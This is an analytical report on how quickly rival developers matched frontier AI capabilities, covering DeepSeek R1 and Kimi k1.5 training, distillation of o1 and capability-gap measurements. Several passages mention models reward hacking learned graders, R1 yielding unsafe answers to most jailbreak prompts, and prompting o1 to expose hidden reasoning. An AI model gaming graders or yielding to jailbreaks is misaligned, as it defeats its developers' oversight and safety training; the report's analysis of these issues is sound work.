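The problems needed answers that a program could check. DeepSeek collected about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check. It also did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning problems, because in large-scale training the model learns to get high marks from such a grader without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

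For the fourth step DeepSeek used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that it had published in early 2024. GRPO compares each solution with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward of this solution − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for using the markers.

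- Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = +1.73, and the software makes it more probable.
- Each wrong solution has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = −0.58, and the software makes it a little less probable.

If only one solution is correct, its advantage rises to +3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. To keep training stable, the algorithm caps how much credit a good solution can earn by becoming more probable in one update, and it applies a small penalty if the model drifts too far from a recent copy of itself.

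The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict from an unfinished solution how good the result will be. That prediction is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the model may later correct earlier steps. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a great deal of memory and compute.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each, and the model's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions also grew longer, although the rewards did not depend on length, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The word "wait" hardly appeared in its solutions early in training but became common after step 8,000.

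R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. Cold start. DeepSeek picked out correct, readable solutions by R1-Zero, and used human annotators and an existing model to rewrite them in a conversational style. It then trained the base model on a few thousand of these.
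2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning. This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The extra reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but DeepSeek accepted that for the sake of readability.
3. Training on selected answers. The model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, and trained on the whole set.
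4. Reinforcement learning on everything. DeepSeek now also rewarded answers that were helpful and harmless, as judged by neural networks. It used these judges only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model started to exploit them if training went on for longer.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
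| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (quality of answers to open questions) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The four stages made R1 a much better product, but they added only two points on AIME, and R1 did worse than R1-Zero on science questions. A developer may therefore have a rough research model with a dangerous skill well before it has anything fit to release.

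In a later revision of the paper, DeepSeek put the cost of this training at $294,000, for 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. That is about a fortieth of what Cottier estimated for GPT-3's final training run. The $294,000 leaves out the base model and the earlier experiments on smaller models. The added cost was small for a company that already had a base model as good as V3, but a newcomer would have to spend far more.

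### Kimi k1.5

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, presented Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that can also work with images. Its technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), describes a similar method. Moonshot first trained the model on a small set of long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that depended mainly on the final answer.

Moonshot also did not use a second network to score unfinished solutions, and gave a further reason. Such a network would penalize a wrong step even if the model later corrected it and reached the right answer. But a model that never takes wrong steps in training gets no practice at recovering from them. If only the final answer counts, the model can learn from the whole sequence of error and correction.

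The two companies differed in the details. DeepSeek trained on multiple-choice questions, while Moonshot excluded them because a model can guess the answer and earn a reward despite bad reasoning. Moonshot also removed any question a model could get right within eight tries without reasoning. It trained a model to judge whether two differently written formulas are equal, and that model was right about 98.5 percent of the time in spot checks. Because the chains of thought kept growing, Moonshot favoured shorter correct solutions.

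Moonshot cites OpenAI's work when introducing the idea of training chains of thought with reinforcement learning. The citation may be only a courtesy, but it suggests that OpenAI's few sentences on the method helped set the direction.

### How close R1 and k1.5 came to o1

DeepSeek and Moonshot compared their models with different versions of o1. Moonshot used the mathematics scores that OpenAI published for o1 in September, while DeepSeek used the higher scores for a version dated 17 December.

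| Benchmark | o1, September | o1, December | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| MATH | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | 89 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 | – |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | – | 61.7 | 53.3 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | – | 48.9 | 49.2 | – |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 47.0 | 30.1 | – |

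Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5*, a news report on the launch, called the model the first from outside OpenAI to match the full o1. In mathematics, k1.5 did match o1's September scores, but it fell slightly short of the December version. In Moonshot's own tests, it also scored below o1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems (62.5 against 67.2), and on MMMU, which tests university-level questions with images (70.0 against 77.3).

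R1 was level with the December version of o1 in mathematics and contest programming. Its 0.6-point lead on the 2024 AIME is too small to be meaningful, since the exam had 30 questions and the gap is less than a fifth of one question. DeepSeek also had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China and copied OpenAI's published scores, so the two models may have been tested under different conditions. On the 2025 exam, which neither model could have seen in training, R1 scored 75 percent and o1 scored 80. Users rated the two about equally. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers.

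R1 did worse outside the areas where a program can check the answer. It answered fewer factual questions correctly than o1, was weaker at editing code, and could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It sometimes produced needlessly long reasoning for easy questions, and could switch to English or Chinese when a user wrote in another language. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each attempt took so long to test, and R1 was not much better at them than the ordinary chat model built on the same base.

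The largest difference was in safety, which shows that a rival can match a dangerous skill long before it matches the safeguards around it. DeepSeek tested several models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time and o1 12.1 percent. An external filter cut R1's rate to 4.3 percent on DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

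### Early guesses about o1

In the autumn of 2024, outsiders did not know that such a simple method would be enough. Qin and colleagues began with the eight chains of thought that OpenAI had published. They found that harder problems tended to have longer chains, from 757 tokens for an English comprehension question to 18,751 for a mathematics problem, and that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked places where the model changed course. This looked to them like a tree search, in which each branch is a possible next step and the model returns to an earlier fork when a branch fails.

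They tried to produce training data of this kind from actual trees:

1. A small mathematics model proposed several possible next steps at each point in a solution. With three options at each of ten levels, the last level alone has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps.
2. To keep the tree manageable, they used a process reward model, which grades every step instead of only the final answer, and cut off branches that it marked as wrong. OpenAI's own o1-mini was the best grader they tested.
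3. A program then traced a path through the tree that took some wrong turnings before it reached the correct answer.
4. GPT-4o rewrote the path as continuous text.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 327 of these texts. The model scored 47.0 percent on the MATH test, compared with 38.6 percent for the same model trained on solutions without the errors and recoveries, so including them did help. But o1-preview had scored 85.5 percent, and even GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had scored 60.3 percent. Much of that gap must come from the small size of the team's model, and the team had said from the start that it did not expect to equal o1. The team also tried a debate between two models and asked people to write down everything they thought while solving a problem.

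Tree search and step-by-step grading were reasonable guesses. OpenAI researchers had published PRM800K, a data set for training process reward models, in 2023, and the o1 post mentioned a learned scoring function. DeepSeek tried both methods. It struggled to define the steps a process reward model should grade and to judge whether each step was right, and it ran into reward hacking. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and when DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search could get stuck on poor solutions. DeepSeek says others might still make these methods work. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so the guesses may have been partly right, but R1 and k1.5 needed neither method.

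The simple method was also easy to miss. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their solutions grew longer but repetitive, and their AIME scores hardly improved. DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters and more, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics improved in a later test. A university group that had the right idea in October 2024 could easily have tried it on a small model and given up.

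OpenAI's hint about the method, "reinforcement learning on chains of thought", did little to narrow the search because it was compatible with tree search, step-by-step grading and the method DeepSeek and Moonshot ended up using. A capability warning would probably contain less detail than that hint. DeepSeek and Moonshot could make up for the missing details because they had the chips and staff to try several approaches on large models.

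### Reproductions of R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It also released the paper and six smaller models distilled from R1, so all five layers were now public.

DeepSeek had also compared two ways of training an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview. When DeepSeek instead trained it on the 800,000 examples collected for R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning, it scored 72.6 percent. For a developer with a model of this size, R1's outputs were much more useful than its method. OpenAI had withheld this kind of output by hiding o1's chains of thought.

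Small groups reproduced parts of the work within days. On 24 January 2025, four days after the release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley presented TinyZero, which used R1-Zero's method to teach a small model a number puzzle for about $30. A day later a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had gone from 52 to 77 percent on the MATH test after reinforcement learning on only 8,000 problems. The group started with a better model than Qin and colleagues had used, but it also gained more, 25 points against 10. It had probably begun similar experiments before it read DeepSeek's paper, since it reported its results only five days after the release.

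In February another Berkeley team used further reinforcement learning to raise the AIME score of DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 29 to 43 percent. *RLVE* (2025), a later paper on reinforcement learning, cites the project, DeepScaleR, under a title that includes the claim that it surpasses o1-preview, but its score was slightly below the 44.6 percent OpenAI reported for o1-preview. In March ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO, an open training system that reached 50 percent with the same 32-billion-parameter model on which DeepSeek had reached 47 percent. By May, *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), which proposes a different training algorithm, had cited DAPO and three other such projects.

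These projects reproduced the method on small models. None repeated R1's training at full size, which took 512 H800 chips and a base model like V3. In early March, about six weeks after R1's release, Alibaba reported that a new version of QwQ scored 79.5 percent on AIME, level with R1. But Alibaba had been working on its own reasoning models since at least the previous November.

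## Why matching was fast: independent work, public clues or copied outputs

Followers could have matched o1 within months because they were already working on the same idea, because papers and leaks had given them clues, or because they trained on OpenAI's outputs. The cause matters more than the length of the lag in judging what a capability warning would add. A rival that was about to match the capability anyway gains little from a warning, and a rival that relies on copying needs access to the system, which a warning does not give.

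### Independent work

In January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had little reason to flatter a competitor, and he could compare DeepSeek's paper with OpenAI's unpublished method. But he knew no more than other outsiders about when or why DeepSeek started its work. DeepSeek could have found the method by itself and still have started looking for it because of o1.

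DeepSeek had some of what it needed to build R1 well before OpenAI announced o1. About seven months before the announcement, it published GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, in a paper on a mathematics model. Neither DeepSeek's paper on R1 nor Moonshot's on k1.5 gives the date when the company began training long chains of thought.

The release dates suggest that o1 had some effect on when rivals released their own models. No company had released a comparable reasoning model before September 2024, and then DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot all did within 130 days. If each had followed its own timetable, the dates would probably be more spread out.

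But a common cause could produce the same cluster. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that a model already gives some of the time. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that training can move the correct answer to the top if it is already among a model's 15 most probable answers. Several companies may have had base models good enough for this by late 2024. DeepSeek's early failures with small models fit that explanation.

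Anthropic may have been faster than any of them. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and thinks this plausible. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, five months after the announcement, so its public lag greatly overstates the time it needed if the story is true. A team could hardly do this in two weeks without a strong base model, working software and probably some earlier experiments. Two weeks would also understate OpenAI's technical lead, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

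### The parallel 3-SAT results of October 2026

The dates are clearer in a case from theoretical computer science. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best method needs about 2^(δn) steps on hard formulas, for some fixed δ greater than zero. To refute the hypothesis, an algorithm must solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent shrinks toward zero as a fraction of n as n grows.

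OpenAI announced a subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT on 26 October 2026. Anthropic published *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) a day later, with its own computer-checked proof. Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens.

Anthropic published its paper one day after OpenAI's announcement, but it had made the discovery ten days before the announcement. The announcement could therefore have sped up only the paper, not the discovery. If the two companies had been rival states, a warning from OpenAI on 20 October would have described something that Anthropic's model had already done.

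OpenAI's model must also have found its algorithm some time before the announcement, so ten days does not measure Anthropic's lead. Anthropic is the only source for its own date and does not explain why it set a model to work on this problem in October. The two models could draw on the same recent research. Anthropic's paper lists 92 earlier works, the latest from 2026.

The result has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The case still matters for matching because two frontier developers reached the same level of ability before either had said so in public.

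### Papers and leaks before o1

Outsiders had heard about OpenAI's work on reasoning long before it released o1. In November 2023, reports leaked of a project called Q*. They described a new model that could solve certain mathematical problems if given vast computing resources. In 2024 the press reported on a successor codenamed Strawberry, which Willison identified with o1 on the day of its release. OpenAI had also published a paper in 2023 on rewarding each step of a solution.

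The leaks about Q* did not obviously help rivals. No rival released a model comparable to o1 in the ten months between the first reports on Q* and o1's release. DeepSeek released one ten weeks after o1 came out. If knowing roughly what OpenAI was doing had been enough, a rival should have matched it sooner.

The clues also suggested the wrong methods, at least for R1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specialises in reinforcement learning for language models, collected them in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* within days of o1's release. He took Q* to be a search through a tree of possible reasoning steps, and he thought that OpenAI rewarded each step, as in its 2023 paper. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1-preview, as much as Anthropic had charged for the large model Claude 3 Opus at its launch. Lambert doubted that o1 was bigger than GPT-4o, so he guessed that the price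 was high because o1 wrote several versions of each step and scored them. He also thought that OpenAI had paid skilled people to write out complex chains of reasoning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported a similar view among observers, that the model had learned from step-by-step reasoning written by humans.

R1-Zero needed no tree search, no scores for individual steps and no human solutions. Lambert expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to make than an open copy of ChatGPT, but DeepSeek released one four months later. He was right on other points, including that large-scale reinforcement learning was central and that OpenAI had probably deployed a single model.

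Beyond what had already leaked, o1's release proved that the approach worked very well. Anyone could now look at the scores and try o1-preview on their own problems. According to an unconfirmed second-hand account, rivals had not tried hard to copy OpenAI before the release because they did not know how important the work was or how good the results were. According to the same account, OpenAI's staff wrongly believed that other leading companies had already worked out something similar, and would have been less willing to release o1 if they had known the truth.

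If this is true, o1 is a better example of the four-minute-mile effect than GPT-3, because it turned a rumour companies could ignore into a result they had to match. The episode would also show how badly a developer can misjudge its rivals, even when staff move between companies and talk to one another. A government deciding whether a warning would reveal anything has to make the same judgement about a foreign laboratory, usually with less information.

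### A rumour about mathematics in September 2026

In a more recent case, a rumour was enough to prompt an attempt. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions with a prize of $1 million each. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had a new, unreleased model much stronger than its predecessors, and it set AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Writing the proof in a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

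The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

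OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for almost a year using AI, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says that it saw none of their work before they published it, and that the two proofs differ significantly. OpenAI seems to have known only that someone had succeeded, not exactly at what, so this is one of the closest documented cases to a warning that a capability exists with no further details.

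Even here, the rumour may have brought the result forward by only a few weeks. OpenAI cites both the rumour and the strength of its new model as reasons for the effort, and a company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for their drafts. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that data from their use, with identifying details removed, helped to improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out.

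The rumour about Q* led to no visible result in ten months, while this one led to a proof in four days. The most likely reason is that the company that heard this one had less work left to do. OpenAI already had the model in 2026 and only had to decide what to use it for, whereas a rival in 2023 would have had to invent a way of training a new kind of model.

Software security may work the same way. Willison cites the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that a rumour of a bug is now enough to find it, because anyone who hears that a program has an unpatched flaw can set AI agents to look for it. A warning that names the software in which an AI system found flaws could therefore help a rival much more than one that describes only how skilled the system is.

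### Distilling o1

A follower that trains on another company's outputs can skip much of the search for a method. After the attempt with tree search by Qin and colleagues, the same research group tried this on o1. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*, published the results in November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected mathematics problems of olympiad level that had numerical answers, and left out proofs and problems that depended on pictures.
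2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the existing solutions to make them longer and more detailed.
3. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba, on these solutions so that it got used to writing at length.
4. They prompted o1 to produce long chains of thought, and trained the model on tens of thousands of them.

OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, so the fourth step took careful prompting. OpenAI's terms of use restricted such copying, and the team gave this as its reason for not fully disclosing the distilled material.

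| Model | AIME 2024, problems solved out of 30 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 | 85.5% |
| Distilled 72-billion-parameter model | 13 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 | 90.0% |

The distilled model beat o1-preview on AIME by a single problem, which could easily be chance. It scored far below o1-mini, a smaller o1 model that was especially good at mathematics and seems to have been the teacher. Distillation also cannot explain all of the improvement on the team's earlier 47 percent on MATH, because the new base model was ten times as large and specialised in mathematics. Still, a university group had roughly matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests without finding out how OpenAI had trained it.

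To test how far the effect reached beyond mathematics, the team also trained a general 72-billion-parameter model on 10,750 of the distilled examples, in English and Chinese. The model's ratings on two tests of general answers rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its score on short factual questions did not improve, and its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0 to 86.5. A follower that distils a reasoning model may thus pick up its way of working through problems without gaining its factual knowledge, and may lose some of its own model's safety training.

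Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can rarely do better than its teacher. They also say undisclosed distillation was widespread among groups claiming to have replicated o1. If so, some of the short lags in late 2024 are evidence of access to OpenAI's models more than of rivals' own research.

### Accusations against Chinese developers

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, the White House's new AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" in a television interview but did not describe it, Fortune (2025) reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said instead that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built them on others' published work.

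Chen's remark and OpenAI's accusation date from the same month, and both could be true. DeepSeek could have found the training method by itself and applied it to a base model trained partly on OpenAI's outputs.

DeepSeek has conceded something close to this. Science News reported that, in the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the data for its base model came from the public internet and could have unintentionally included text written by OpenAI's models or others. Such text could have helped because, on Kambhampati's account, reinforcement learning depends on how well the base model guesses, and answers from a stronger model would improve its guesses.

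The evidence that R1 needed o1's reasoning is much weaker. OpenAI hid the chains of thought that would have been most useful to copy. DeepSeek's method also improved a small Alibaba mathematics model that came out before o1 and so cannot have been trained on o1's outputs. Lewis Tunstall, who worked on an open reproduction of R1 at the AI company Hugging Face, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he cannot be completely sure DeepSeek used no OpenAI examples. But he thinks the reproductions show that reinforcement learning alone can achieve very high performance.

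In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling Claude. Epoch AI puts the alleged volume for MiniMax at 10 million exchanges or more. At about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is Lambert's guess, that makes 100 billion tokens:

10,000,000 exchanges × 10,000 tokens = 100 billion tokens

DeepSeek needed about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, to turn ordinary open-weight models into reasoning models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the small number of examples the most surprising part of R1 (quoted by Willison). MiniMax would have had 25 times as much text, which Lambert thinks could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training.

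Outsiders have tried to check such claims by comparing the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. One such comparison could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

### Copying and the tenfold compute gap

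In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A technique that doubles everyone's training efficiency does not narrow such a gap, so developers with less compute need advantages that the leaders cannot also use.

Better research by rivals is unlikely to explain why matching was fast. Developers with little compute have good reasons to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has produced several important ideas of this kind. But most of a developer's compute goes on experiments, so richer companies can test more ideas. They also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI also developed the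 first reasoning models.

Copying other companies' ideas helps more, but the leaders can do it too, since they also read DeepSeek's papers. Followers also need time to train their own models, however well they understand the leader's. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend far more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying does not spare them the search for a method.

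Distillation favours followers because the leaders have no stronger model to copy. How much it saves depends on the range of skills the follower wants. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's models, those models reached a given score on MATH with less than a hundredth of the pretraining compute otherwise needed. On science questions, the saving was only several-fold. For broad ability, Epoch AI relies on rough comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time.

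Distillation also has limits. It works less well with smaller student models, and a student may do well on familiar tests but poorly elsewhere. Followers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get a model that can reason in many kinds of setting. Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

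R1 does not fit this argument well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. If the guess is right, DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming despite such a gap in training compute. Epoch AI accepts that this could happen again after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. A new method gives everyone who adopts it big gains at first, so a follower that adopts it early can catch up before the leader has scaled it up.

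The conclusion is also about matching a model's overall capabilities, whereas a capability warning concerns one dangerous skill. The reduction in compute on MATH suggests that a follower could copy a single skill with far less compute than it would need to match the whole model. But mathematics with numerical answers is unusually easy to copy, and nobody has measured the same effect for skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

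### What a bare warning could feed

A government can usually send a warning while the system is still closed to outsiders, so the rival has no outputs to distil. Warning about a system already on sale would be riskier, because the rival would learn which model to query and what to ask it about. In that case the developer would need to restrict access before the government sent the warning.

A warning also cannot replace a follower's own earlier work. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, Moonshot's chips and staff, and the strong base models both companies had by late 2024 did not depend on what OpenAI announced. A warning could lead a rival government to give such a team more chips or revive a project the team had shelved. That would help most if the team had fallen behind for lack of support, and hardly at all if it was about to finish.

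A warning could help most when a rival has heard rumours but does not know whether to believe them. The reports on Q* were public for ten months, and companies could read them as hype. A formal message from a government that had tested the system would be harder to dismiss. The rival would still be as unsure about the method as Lambert was in September 2024, but it would be more willing to pay for a long search. It would save the most time if, like OpenAI in September 2026, it already had a model that could do the job and had not thought to try.

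## Measured gaps between leaders and followers, 2025 and 2026

Each earlier case covers one capability and a few followers. Several organisations have estimated how far followers are behind overall, usually in months. Their figures for 2025 and 2026 range from just over one month to about eight, and much of the spread comes from how they calculate the gap and which tests they use.

### Turning test scores into months

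The calculation has three steps:

1. Put all the models on one scale of capability.
2. Take the score of the follower's best model on a given date.
3. Find when the leader first had a model that good, and count the time since then.

The first step is the hardest, because developers report results on different tests, and a test stops separating models once they all score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, both use item response theory, a method from school examinations. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task is

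p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability of the model − difficulty of the task))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The method can compare models given different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks and also estimates how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with ability. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

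As an example, the table compares Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, with the American models that led the index in the preceding months. The scores come from Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China.

| Released | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.64 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.03 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 146.76 |
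| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | 147.42 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 145.26 |

Epoch treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. Qwen3 scored 1.23 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.50 below o3, so it had passed Gemini 2.5 Pro but not yet matched o3. Qwen3 was released 122 days, or four months, after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Counting from o3 instead, the next model above, gives a gap of 100 days. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores puts the matching date at about 4 April and the gap at 112 days. These estimates are close because the two American models came out only three weeks apart.

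The uncertainty in the scores matters more. Epoch gives Qwen3 a range of 141.9 to 148.4. The gap would be 151 days if Qwen3 scored at the bottom of that range, where it had passed only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 16 days if it scored at the top, where it had passed Grok 4. This calculation is rough because it treats the American scores as exact, but it shows that a single comparison is weak evidence of the gap's size.

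Scores are comparable only within the same version of the index, because Epoch recalculates them as it adds results. Epoch put o3 at 144.16 in October 2025, 146.76 a few months later and 147.27 in May 2026. Comparing Qwen3's 145.26 with o3's October score would wrongly suggest that Qwen3 had beaten o3. Epoch added seven more benchmarks to the index in mid-2026, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

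### When the leader stands still

When the leader releases few models, counting from the model above gives a much shorter gap than counting from the model below. The longest gap in Epoch's comparison is 14 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the first Chinese model that surpassed it, in May 2024. But GPT-4 remained the best American model until Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024. Counting from that day, the Chinese model was between two and three months behind.

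Both numbers are defensible. China took 14 months to match the level the United States reached in March 2023, and for most of that time the United States did not advance beyond that level.

A third method is to fit a smooth line to each country's best models and measure how many months apart the lines are. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) applies all three methods to Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 was between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which gives a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The fitted lines give a gap of 6.1 months.

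Fitted lines reduce the effect of chance differences in release dates and show whether a gap is growing or shrinking, but they also smooth out real changes. If Kimi K3 was the start of faster progress in China, a line fitted mostly to older models would not show it.

### Time still needed to match today's leader

All these figures look backward. They give the age of the American models that a Chinese model can now equal. A government considering a warning would want to know how long the rival still needs to reach the leader's newest model:

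time still needed = difference in score ÷ the follower's rate of improvement

The two answers are the same only if the leader and the follower improve steadily at the same speed. If the leader has just made a large jump, the follower has further to go than the backward gap suggests.

scaling01 also estimated when Chinese developers would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the model with exceptional cyber skills that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Its estimated ECI score was 161, or 5.5 points above Kimi K3. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need

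5.5 ÷ 13.8 = 0.40 years, or about five months

That puts the date in December 2026, eight months after Anthropic's announcement. A line fitted to all the leading Chinese models gave March 2027, or 11 months after the announcement, with a 90 percent range of about 9 to 14 months. So the backward gap in July was about five months, while the predicted lag for the newest capability was eight to eleven months. The score of 161 is uncertain, with a range of 158 to 166, because Epoch had not scored Mythos Preview and scaling01 converted the score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

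### Epoch's averages for China and for open-weight models

Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models covers 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it measures how long it had been since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day. The gap averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. Every frontier model in that period was American, and by the end of it no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which was eight months old.

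Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. It reported a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The calculated average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months.

China was seven months behind and open-weight models only three, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that the open-weight figure includes American models. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so the open-weight gap closed completely for a while even though China was still behind.

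The comparison of countries also gives every day equal weight in its average, while the October study of open-weight models gives equal weight to every step on the capability scale. The wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 lasted more than a year but covered only a small part of the scale, so it probably counts for more in the country average.

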